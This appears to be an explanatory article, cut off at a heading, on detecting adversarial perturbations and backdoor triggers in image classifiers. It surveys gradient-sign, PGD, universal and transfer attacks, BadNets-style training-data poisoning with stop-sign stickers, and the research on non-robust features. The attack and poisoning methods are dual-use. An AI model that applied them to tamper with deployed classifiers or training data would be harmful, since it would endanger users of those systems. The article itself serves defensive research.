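# Detecting adversarial inputs and backdoor triggers with a classifier's own features

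## Adversarial inputs, backdoor triggers and the task of a detector

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or types of traffic sign. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. A network can be very accurate on ordinary pictures and still fail on pictures that someone has tampered with. An attacker can compute a change to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the network mislabel it. The changed picture is called an adversarial input. An attacker can also add altered examples to the training data, so that the trained network outputs a label the attacker chose whenever a picture contains a particular pattern, called the backdoor trigger.

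A detector is a second program that tries to identify tampered pictures. Many researchers build theirs around the attacked classifier, called the target model. The malicious part of a picture must affect the target model to do harm, so the model's intermediate calculations should contain some trace of it. The worry is that such a detector relies on a model the attacker has already fooled.

### From image to label

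The intermediate calculations are simple to write down. In the notation of Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, a classifier passes the image $x$, as a list of pixel values, through $L$ hidden layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies a simple non-linear function $\phi$:

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i), \qquad a_0 = x.$$

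The vector $a_i$ holds the activations of layer $i$. After the last hidden layer, one more weighted sum gives a score for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the class with the highest number becomes the label.

The target model's internal features are the activations at one hidden layer, usually the last one, $a_L$. In the digit classifier that Gu and colleagues attacked, the image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, there are 10 classes, and the last hidden layer has 512 units, so the internal features are 512 numbers. The label depends on the image only through those numbers, so an attack that changes the label must change them, though not necessarily in a way that looks unusual.

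Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is large when the network gives the correct label $y$ for an image $x$ a low probability. The trainer computes how the loss changes with each weight. The same calculation also shows how the loss changes with each pixel, which an attacker can use.

### Adversarial perturbations

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) drew attention to adversarial examples in deep networks. It suggested that they are extremely rare yet dense, like the rational numbers, so that one lies close to virtually every test image. An adversarial example now usually means an input $x + \delta$ that the target model gets wrong, where $x$ is an ordinary image and the perturbation $\delta$ changes no pixel by more than a small amount $\epsilon$ ($\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$). Some attacks limit the overall length of $\delta$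 instead.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a recipe that needs only one step:

$$\delta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry for each pixel. To raise the loss, the attacker brightens each pixel with a positive entry by $\epsilon$ and darkens each pixel with a negative entry by $\epsilon$. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, an $\epsilon$ of 0.25 gave a shallow classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A stronger network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, but people can still read the digits. Goodfellow and colleagues also changed a label from GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, with an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

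Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such small changes matter because they add up. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum over $n$ pixels, with weights of average size $m$. If every pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by $\epsilon m n$. With 784 pixels and $\epsilon = 0.25$, that is $196m$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically move the sum by only about $7m$ if the weights are all of similar size. So $\delta$ affects the model much more than random noise of the same size, though it may look like noise to a person.

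The arithmetic is right for one weighted sum, but it is less clear whether it explains what happens in a deep network. The linear account assumes that the network behaves like a single linear function near the image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported a direct test in which this assumption failed. The image and its gradient-sign version lay in different linear regions of the network, and the network was more non-linear in the attack's direction than in a random one. The gradient-sign recipe still works. Whether the resulting perturbation contains patterns that really do predict the label (non-robust features) is a separate question.

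A later attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), improves on the single step by taking many small gradient-sign steps and pulling the image back inside the permitted range around $x$ after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at nearly the same loss but far apart, with angles between the perturbations close to 90°. This makes a defender's job harder, because a single image has a great many good perturbations that don't resemble one another pixel by pixel.

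An attacker can also look for one perturbation that works on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues built one in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) by going through 10,000 photographs. Whenever the current perturbation failed to change a photograph's label, they added the smallest extra perturbation that would change it, then trimmed the total back to the size limit. The limit was 10 brightness units, in photographs whose largest pixel value averaged about 250. The finished perturbation changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of photographs not used to build it, depending on the network.

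All of this assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the target model's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker lacks the weights, but perturbations often transfer from one model to another. A universal perturbation that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed on one network changed more than half of the labels on each of five others. An attacker can therefore train a substitute model, craft adversarial inputs against it, and send them to the target. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) described an attacker who could observe only the labels that a remote network gave to chosen inputs, and whose adversarial examples still fooled that network 84.24% of the time. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow needed only 800 queries to build substitutes for classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. The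 hosted classifiers misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the resulting adversarial examples, respectively.

Transfer between models is uneven, though. Among digit classifiers, Papernot and colleagues found that at least 49% of the examples made for one deep network also fooled another trained on different data. In a second comparison, they made examples on five kinds of model, including deep networks and decision trees. The share that fooled a deep network ranged from 0.82% to 38.27%, depending on the kind of model the examples were made on.

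### Backdoor triggers

A backdoor attacker creates a weakness through training instead of having to search for one. The attack by Gu and colleagues on digit classifiers remains the standard example. They copied some of the training images, put a small bright pattern or a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies false labels and added them to the training set. In one version, the goal was to make the network classify every marked digit as the next digit up. They then trained the network on the mixture without changing its architecture.

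The resulting network misclassified 0.48% of clean test digits, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without the backdoor. On digits with the single-pixel trigger, it gave the attacker's label more than 99% of the time. A customer who checks accuracy on clean images will see nothing wrong. The attack still worked when triggered images made up only 10% of the training data.

Gu and colleagues repeated the experiment with traffic signs, using a trigger about the size of a Post-it note. The network classified more than 90% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the photo as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

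Gu and colleagues then compared one traffic-sign network's average activations on clean and triggered images. In the last convolutional layer (a layer that slides small filters across the picture), they found three groups of units that were active only when the trigger was present. This is early evidence that a classifier's own features can help detect triggers. But their task was easier than a defender's, because they knew the trigger and could sort the images before comparing them, while a defender has to work out which images contain a trigger.

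Later attackers have used more sophisticated triggers than the corner patch. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys triggers that blend faintly into the whole picture, triggers that warp it slightly, and triggers that a generator tailors to each input. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned examples keep their correct labels, so a person inspecting the training set sees no mislabelled pictures. Two quantities describe most of these attacks. The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the training set, and the attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen label.

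### What the two attacks have in common

Both attacks start from an ordinary image and add something to it. Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Let the Noise Speak*, base a single detector for both on this idea. They write every malicious input as original content plus a malicious component, which is either a perturbation $\delta$ or a trigger $t$. This is a slight simplification for triggers, because a sticker replaces the pixels underneath it and a warp moves pixels around. One can always define $t$ as the difference between the tampered and original images, but then $t$ varies from image to image even when the attacker's pattern stays the same.

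The two attacks differ mostly in when the attacker acts and what the attacker can access. An adversarial perturbation exploits a weakness in a model that its owner trained normally, and the attacker need not act until the model is in use. A backdoor attacker needs some control over the training data or the training process, so the defender also has to suspect the training set and the target model. The attacks also look different in the input. A perturbation is faint and usually covers the whole image, whereas a trigger can be clearly visible and confined to a corner. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists "evasion" (the adversarial case) and "backdoor poisoning" as separate attacks on a model's integrity.

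Shahriar and colleagues observe that methods for detecting adversarial inputs look for unusually uncertain predictions, whereas methods for detecting backdoor triggers look for unusually consistent ones.

### What a detector has to do

Defenders face three detection tasks. The first is to decide at test time whether to flag an input to a working classifier. The second is to flag individual poisoned examples in the training set, before or after training. The third is to determine whether a finished model has a backdoor at all, which is a separate problem with its own methods, such as trying to reconstruct the trigger from the weights. The detectors relevant here judge single examples, at test time or in the training set.

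Such a detector computes an anomaly score for each example and flags those whose score exceeds a threshold. Proposals differ in what information the detector may use. Shahriar and colleagues, for instance, assume the defender has the target model's internal features and a small trusted set of clean images from every class, but doesn't know which attack to expect. Proposals also differ on whether the detector should flag failed attacks. Shahriar and colleagues want it to flag perturbations that are too weak to change the label or that transfer poorly, as an early warning. A detector that looks only for unusual predictions has little evidence of such attacks.

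A detector's performance also depends on what the attacker knows. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the detector and searches for an input that both fools the classifier and gets a low anomaly score. Good results against attackers who don't know about the detector are weak evidence that it will withstand an adaptive attack.

### Measuring a detector

Two metrics recur in the experiments. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that the detector flags. Lowering the detection threshold catches more attacks but also flags more benign inputs. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random malicious input gets a higher anomaly score than a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

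AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors, but users most need to know how many attacks a detector catches at a false positive rate they can accept, and detectors with the same AUROC can differ widely on this. Suppose one detector scores 95% of attacks above every benign input and the other 5% below every benign input. Its AUROC is 0.95, and it can catch 95% of attacks with no false positives. Suppose another scores every attack above 95% of benign inputs and below the remaining 5%. Its AUROC is also 0.95, but it catches no attacks unless the user accepts a false positive rate of at least 5%.

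False positives matter a lot because attacks are usually rare. Suppose a classifier receives 1,000,000 inputs, including 100 attacks, and the detector catches 90% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. It raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones (1% of the 999,900 benign inputs), so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000.

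The same is true outside images. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) considered a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected that security staff who get mostly false alarms would soon ignore every alarm.

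The same detector is much more precise on a heavily poisoned training set. If 5,000 of 50,000 training examples carry a trigger, a detector that catches 90% of poisoned examples and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones will flag 4,500 poisoned examples and 450 clean ones. About 91% of the flagged examples are then poisoned. Wrongly discarding 450 clean training examples also does much less harm than turning away thousands of legitimate users.

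## What an adversarial perturbation contains

There are two main explanations for why an adversarial perturbation fools a classifier when random noise of the same size rarely does. The perturbation may add patterns that people can't see but that also predict the wrong class in ordinary pictures. Or it may exploit an accidental property of one trained network and have nothing to do with the class the network outputs. This matters for detecting attacks from the target model's internal features. If perturbations contain real class patterns, the internal features of an attacked image may look much like those of an ordinary image from the wrong class. A perturbation that exploits an accidental property is more likely to produce unusual features.

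### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made the case for real class patterns. Their definitions cover a task with two classes, where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They rescale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

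$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho.$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if a correlation of at least $\gamma$ remains after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation for every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted perturbations. A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero and fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. Such a feature helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class.

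Ordinary training uses any feature that predicts the label to lower the loss, so a classifier learns non-robust features along with robust ones. Adversarial training discourages reliance on non-robust features by computing the loss on the perturbed version of each training image that makes the loss highest. Ilyas and colleagues treat the activations in a neural network's last hidden layer as its features.

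They first tried to remove the non-robust features from a set of images. For each training image $x$, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained classifier's internal features matched those for $x$. They gave the result the label of $x$. This copy should contain only the features of $x$ that the robust classifier uses. They then trained a new network on the copies in the ordinary way, and it had good accuracy even under attack. When they made the copies with an ordinary classifier instead, the new network had almost no resistance to attack.

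The protection weakens as perturbations get larger. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 3/255 of the brightness range, the network trained on robust copies still classified 42.2% of test images correctly. At 8/255 its accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Crawford and colleagues found that most successful attacks on the weaker network at 8/255 again used non-robust features, so training on robust copies had not stopped the network from relying on them.

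### Learning from mislabelled images

The best-known experiment by Ilyas and colleagues does the reverse and leaves only non-robust features to learn from. It has four steps.

1. Train an ordinary classifier $C$ on the original images.
2. For each training image $x$, choose a target class $t$ and compute a small perturbation that makes $C$ output $t$:
$$x_{adv} = \underset{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; L_C(x', t).$$
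3. Store the perturbed image with the label $t$. To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with the wrong labels.
4. Train a new network from scratch on this set, then test it on ordinary, unperturbed images with their correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the target classes either at random or by a fixed rule that gave every image of one class the same wrong label. The new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly with random targets and 43.7% with fixed ones. Guessing would give 10%, and a network trained on the original images reached 95.3%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the scores were 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with fixed ones.

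With fixed targets, the network could not have scored 43.7% by learning from the visible shapes. Suppose the rule assigns birds the target "cat", so that every image labelled "cat" shows a bird. A network that learned from the shapes would call real birds cats and get nearly every test image wrong. The network must instead have learned something from the images labelled "cat" that also appears in real pictures of cats, and the perturbations are the only plausible source.

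Random targets give a higher score but weaker evidence, as *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains. For example, a robust feature might equal 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabelling removes its correlation with the label. An attack towards "cat" may then raise the feature from −1 to −0.9 in a picture of a dog, which is far too little to reverse it but restores a slight correlation that a new network can learn. Ilyas and colleagues note that Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and obtained a small amount of test accuracy from it. Fixed targets control for the leakage because the robust features are then strongly associated with the wrong class.

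Wallace (2019) raised a different objection in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showing that a new network can learn from mislabelled images even without perturbations. The wrong labels come from another model and carry information about how that model classifies images. If it calls a horse on grass a frog, the new network can learn that green backgrounds go with frogs, which is often true. On this reading, the relabelling experiment copies what one classifier has learned into another. Engstrom and colleagues accept this description and say that it amounts to their own hypothesis, because copying could produce an accurate network only if what was copied included patterns that hold in ordinary images. Their reply seems right, but it means that the experiment detects only patterns that the attacked classifier had already learned to use.

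The result has held up. Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on five sets of medical images and got accuracy well above chance on all of them, including 59.24% on a tissue-slide task where guessing gives 11%. They used only random targets, so some of that accuracy may come from leakage. But they also found that adversarial training, which discourages non-robust features, lowered accuracy on the same task from 88.55% to 76.08%. This is separate evidence that the ordinary classifier benefited from features that the robust one avoided.

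"Useful" here means useful on average, for a classifier trained on labels. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which robust models do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the ordinary models' errors to non-robust features. It also cites a 2023 argument that these features help only under supervised training. The unmodified images could cause false positives in a detector, since they contain the misleading pattern without any attacker adding it.

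### Perturbations from which a new network learns nothing

The experiment shows that perturbations can contain class information, but not that they must. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs perturbations that fool a classifier but contain almost nothing that a new network can use.

An ordinary targeted attack takes small steps that lower the target model's loss for the wrong class. If the attack is turning a dog into an aeroplane, some of those steps may make the picture bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran wanted to avoid such steps. He trained ten further networks $f_i$ on the same task as the target model $f$, each from a different random start, and minimised a combined loss:

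$$L(f, x, y_{targ}) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y)\big].$$

The first term of the loss pushes the target model towards the wrong class. The second keeps the other ten networks on the correct class. Making the sky bluer would move all eleven networks in the same direction, so the combined loss favours changes that affect only the target model.

The resulting perturbations fooled the target model 98.6% of the time with a limit of 8/255 per pixel. They were also tested on a freshly trained network that was not among the ten networks used in the loss. They made it output the same wrong class only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD perturbations, so the perturbations relied on something specific to the target model.

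Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. On clean images, a network trained on ordinary PGD perturbations scored 23.7%, while one trained on the new perturbations scored 2.5%, well below the 10% expected from guessing. The second network scored 75.9% when Nakkiran used the shifted labels, which count "cat" as the correct answer for a bird, so it had learned from the visible objects and ignored the perturbations.

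Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that removing bugs from models won't end adversarial examples, because useful non-robust features will remain, and not that all adversarial examples come from features. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between features and transfer. Ilyas and colleagues had trained five network architectures on the relabelled images and found that the architectures that learned the most from them were also the easiest to fool with perturbations made on the original network. Nakkiran's perturbations fit this trend, since they hardly transfer and a network can learn almost nothing from them.

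Engstrom and colleagues also replied that networks trained with fixed targets follow the non-robust features more than the visible ones, but the evidence for this is weaker. Nakkiran's own runs with ordinary PGD gave mixed results. When he limited the overall length of the perturbation, the network scored 33.2% on the correct labels and 27.3% on the shifted ones, which agrees with the reply. When he limited the change to each pixel instead, it scored 23.7% and 40.4%, so it followed the visible features more. Both runs scored well above chance on the correct labels, but the balance between the two kinds of features evidently depends on how the perturbations are made.

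Nakkiran also built a task in which the data contain no fragile direction. Every image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear rule can separate the two classes even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. Yet when a network was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training examples, including those with wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the training data gave a robust network. The vulnerability came from overfitting, where a network bends its decision boundary to fit individual training examples.

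Nakkiran also called the definition of a useful, non-robust feature vacuous, because for any robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that gives the same values on all the data. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) gives a similar construction, which adds a useless fragile term to a useful robust feature. The sum counts as useful and non-robust, though its fragile part predicts nothing. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their definition allows this, but answered by pointing to their relabelling experiment. An attack on such a feature would change only the useless term, so a network trained with fixed targets would learn to associate the robust part with the wrong label and fail on clean images, but their networks didn't fail. The formal definition is therefore too loose, and the relabelling experiment is the better test of whether a perturbation contains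 class information.

### How many attacks are adversarial bugs

Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial example an adversarial bug if it doesn't add or remove any predictive feature of the data. They asked how often an ordinary attack produces an adversarial bug.

Their measure builds on the idea behind Nakkiran's construction. Networks that differ only in their random start tend to learn the same predictive features, so a perturbation that alters those features should affect all of them. Crawford and colleagues trained four extra copies of the target model and averaged their outputs into an ensemble $\tilde f$. For an original image $x_{src}$ and its adversarial version $x_{adv}$, they compute

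$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{src}) \,\|\, \tilde f(x_{adv})\big)}{\rho_{y_{src},\,y_{adv}}}.$$

The numerator is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when the ensemble gives both images the same class probabilities and grows as the probabilities diverge. The denominator is the average distance between clean images from the two classes involved. A score of 1 means that the ensemble's predictions for the two versions differ as much as they do, on average, for a real bird and a real cat. A score near 0 means that the perturbation fooled the target model but barely changed the ensemble's predictions, so it is classified as a bug.

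Crawford and colleagues applied the measure to successful PGD attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Largest change per pixel | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks scoring below 0.01 | 23.1% | 14.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Successful attacks scoring below 0.05 | 51.4% | 32.3% | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
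| Classifier's accuracy under attack | 66.5% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

At 8/255, the strength used in many experiments, nearly every successful attack changes features that the ensemble shares. At 1/255, between a quarter and two-thirds of successful attacks are bugs, depending on the cutoff. The range is wide because there is no clean division between the two types, which Crawford and colleagues describe as the ends of a continuous range.

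The percentages cover only successful attacks, so they don't show that the number of bugs rises between limits of 1/255 and 3/255 even as their share falls. The classifier's accuracy without an attack was 94.1%, so an attack limited to 1/255 causes roughly 28 additional errors per 100 images, and one limited to 3/255 causes about 90. With the cutoff at 0.05, about 14 of those errors are bugs at 1/255 and about 29 are at 3/255. Bugs nearly disappear only when the attack is strong enough to change the shared features in almost any image.

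To check the measure, Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with perturbations made by Nakkiran's method, which score low on it by design. The new networks reached 11.3% accuracy on clean images with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, so they had learned nothing useful about the real classes.

A further check used augmentations, the small random changes made to training images so that a network learns to ignore them. Features learned this way should be stable under the same changes. Crawford and colleagues made targeted perturbations of up to 16/255, then applied flips, crops, slight rotations and colour shifts to the attacked images. With ordinary PGD perturbations, the target model still output the attacker's class for 95.1% of the images. With perturbations built not to transfer, it did so for only 3.9%, and it returned to the correct class for 85.7%.

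A detector could expose an adversarial bug by altering the image slightly and checking whether the label changes, but the same check would miss most ordinary attacks at 16/255. The 95.1% figure may not hold for weaker attacks, because an ordinary attack can easily change shared features at 16/255, whereas many successful attacks at 1/255 are bugs. The $JS_\Delta$ score can't serve as a detector because computing it requires the original image, which a defender doesn't have.

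A change in training can also reduce bugs without affecting non-robust features. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights shift slightly, cut the share of attacks scoring below 0.01 at 1/255 from 23.1% to 0.5%. But the average change per pixel needed to alter the shared features stayed at 0.013, or about 3/255, while adversarial training raised it to 0.051. This is good evidence that the two weaknesses have partly different causes, and it supports the claim by Engstrom and colleagues that fixing bugs will not be enough.

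### Interference between overlapping features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) give a more recent account based on how a network stores its features. They assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activation space. A layer with $n$ units can have at most $n$ directions at right angles to one another. But if most features are absent from most images, the network can store many more than $n$ features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

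Because feature directions overlap, activating feature $i$ at strength $a_i$ also produces a false activation of feature $j$, of size $a_i \langle \vec f_i, \vec f_j \rangle$, where the angle brackets measure how much the two directions overlap. On ordinary images these false activations are few and small, and the network can suppress them with a threshold, but an attacker can make them add up. Suppose 100 features each overlap the target feature by 0.05, and a perturbation activates each of them by 0.1. Each adds 0.005 to the target feature, for a total of 0.5. A threshold of 0.1 would remove any one of these contributions on its own but let most of the total through.

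Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small artificial networks that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by varying how rare the features were in the data, since rare features are easier to pack together. Vulnerability to attack rose with superposition, except for one dip where the network arranged its features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and the ordinary networks had about twice as much interference between features as the robust ones. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links attacks to interference, using toy models and public datasets.

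The evidence from real image classifiers is less direct. Nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis estimated it with sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that describe a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. The autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately for adversarially trained ResNet18 classifiers than for an ordinary one, as we would expect if the robust classifiers had less superposition.

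Adversarial images can also activate more of the autoencoders' features. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 features on average and PGD images activated 351. Such a large difference would help a detector, but it depends on the attack. Images made with the single-step gradient-sign attack activated 128. The higher count for PGD images might also have a cause other than interference, since an autoencoder might need more features to describe any activations unlike those it was trained on.

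Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't say how much of the vulnerability of real classifiers comes from superposition. Their account explains why perturbations look like noise, because an attack that nudges hundreds of unrelated features will not resemble any one of them. It explains the relabelling experiment less well. Gorton and Lewis say that perturbations encode interfering combinations of useful circuits, but a new network that learns to associate the features activated by an attack with the target class does well on clean images. It should do badly if those features are unrelated to the class, so at least part of the perturbation must be more closely related to it.

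### The perturbation without the image

In all these experiments, the networks received the perturbation together with an image. A defender might prefer to study the perturbation by itself. The detector NoiSec is based on this idea and feeds the residual to the target model. Whether this can work depends on how much of the perturbation's effect remains without the image.

For a single linear feature, all of it remains. Take a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, which has 3,072 input values, and a weight vector $w$ of length 1 whose entries all have the same size, $1/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.018$, with either sign. Let the attacker change every value by $\varepsilon = 8/255 \approx 0.031$ in the direction of its weight. The feature $w \cdot x$ then moves by

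$$w \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{3072} |w_i| = \varepsilon\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74.$$

If the signs of $\delta$ are random instead, the sum has mean zero and standard deviation $\varepsilon\|w\| = \varepsilon \approx 0.03$. The aligned perturbation typically moves the feature about 55 times as far as a random one.

Whether a shift of 1.74 is enough to reverse the feature depends on how much the feature varies among ordinary images. If its standard deviation is $\sigma$, then after the rescaling in the definition, the attack lowers the correlation with the label from $\rho$ to $\rho - 1.74/\sigma$. If all the weights are positive, the feature measures overall brightness. If the average brightness of the images has a standard deviation of 0.1, then $\sigma \approx 5.5$ and the attack subtracts only about 0.31, so a strongly predictive feature keeps a positive correlation with the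 label. If instead the weights alternate in a fine pattern along which ordinary images hardly vary, with $\sigma = 0.25$, the attack subtracts about 7. Since $\rho$ can't exceed 1, the feature is then non-robust however well it predicts the label. Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version of this for two bell-shaped clouds of data, where vulnerability arises because distance in pixels differs from distance relative to the spread of the data.

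Because the feature is linear, $w \cdot (x + \delta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \delta$. The second term doesn't depend on the image. It is the feature's value on $\delta$ alone, which is 1.74 for the attack and about 0.03 in magnitude for random noise. If real classifiers were linear, a detector that had the exact perturbation could easily distinguish an attack from random noise.

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) fed a deep network an image $a$, a perturbation $b$ and their sum $c = a + b$ separately, and recorded the full vector of class scores for each. They then computed the Pearson correlation of the scores for $c$ with those for $a$ and with those for $b$. The correlation is 1 if the two vectors rise and fall together perfectly across the classes and 0 if they have no linear relation. Whichever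 of $a$ and $b$ has the higher correlation contributes more to the network's response to $c$.

They first checked the method on pairs of ordinary photographs. In one example, the scores for the sum of the two images had a correlation of 0.88 with those for one photograph and 0.19 with those for the other, and the network gave the sum the first photograph's label. Among 1,000 random pairs, the network gave the sum the label of one of its two photographs in 445 cases. In 96% of these, that photograph was the one with the higher correlation. When they added moderate random noise to a photograph, the correlation with the photograph's scores was still 0.91, and the correlation with the noise was low.

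Zhang and colleagues made a universal perturbation that pushed photographs towards the class "sea lion". The network's scores for an attacked photograph followed its scores for the perturbation alone and had a correlation close to zero with its scores for the clean photograph, so the photograph, rather than the perturbation, acted like noise. A universal perturbation with no target class also dominated the scores, though less strongly.

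If the image acts only as background, it shouldn't matter much which images the attacker uses to build the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by attacking VGG16, a network trained on ImageNet, with perturbations built from Pascal VOC, an unrelated photograph collection. On average over eight target classes, the perturbations made VGG16 assign 74.7% of ImageNet test images to the attacker's class. Up close, the researchers saw patterns resembling sea lions in the sea-lion perturbations.

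Such a perturbation contains strong evidence for a class by the standards of one network, which needn't be evidence by the standards of another. The sea-lion perturbation built on VGG16 sent 82.9% of images to "sea lion" on that network, 13.7% on its close relative VGG19, and 0.01% on ResNet152. It still changed more than a third of ResNet152's labels, but to other classes. So a perturbation can act as a feature in its own right without containing a class pattern that all networks share. (How transfer affects detectors is a matter for the discussion of shared failures.)

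Perturbations computed for a single image gave nearly the opposite result. The scores for the attacked image correlated only weakly with those for the perturbation alone and stayed closer to those for the clean image, even though the network output the wrong class. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such a perturbation forms the features of the wrong class only in combination with its image. They warn that their method assumes the image and the perturbation are independent, which is not true when the attacker computes the perturbation from the image. Their main illustrations use one photograph and one target class, with further cases in a supplement.

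A single unit shows how this can happen. Suppose a unit outputs $\max(0,\, w \cdot x - 4)$, with the same $w$ as before, and that $w \cdot x = 5$ for the original image, so the unit outputs 1. Adding the aligned perturbation raises the sum to 6.74 and the output to 2.74. The perturbation alone gives $1.74 - 4$, which is negative, so the unit outputs 0. Random noise alone also gives 0, so without the image to raise the sum above the threshold of 4, the unit's output is the same for the perturbation and for noise.

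In a deep network the same thing happens at thousands of units. Close to an image $x$, a network with units of this type acts like a linear function:

$$z(x+\delta) \approx z(x) + J(x)\,\delta, \qquad J(x) = W_L D_{L-1}(x) W_{L-1} \cdots D_1(x) W_1.$$

Here $z$ is the vector of class scores, each $W_i$ is a layer's weight matrix, and each $D_i(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit above its threshold and a 0 for the rest. An attacker who starts from $x$ chooses $\delta$ to have a large effect through $J(x)$. Without the image, different units are active, so $\delta$ passes through a different matrix from the one the attacker chose it for. The approximation is rough, since even a small attack can push some units across their thresholds. A universal perturbation has to work through the matrices of thousands of different images, which favours patterns whose effect depends little on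 which units are active. Those patterns are the most likely to keep their effect without the image.

This is a problem for a detector that works from the isolated perturbation, because most attacks target a single image. But Zhang and colleagues measured whether the perturbation alone produces scores like those of the attacked image, and a detector doesn't need it to. The detector only has to distinguish the internal features that an isolated perturbation produces from those that harmless noise produces. It could still do this if the correlation with the attacked image's scores is weak, since the perturbation and the noise can both predict those scores poorly and still produce quite different internal features.

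## NoiSec: letting the attacked model read the residual

NoiSec directly tests whether a defender can detect an attack from the perturbation alone. Shahriar and colleagues estimate any perturbation by subtracting a cleaned copy of the input, produced by a second network, from the input itself. They feed this estimate, called the residual, to the target model by itself and check whether the resulting internal features are unusual.

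### The argument for using the attacked model

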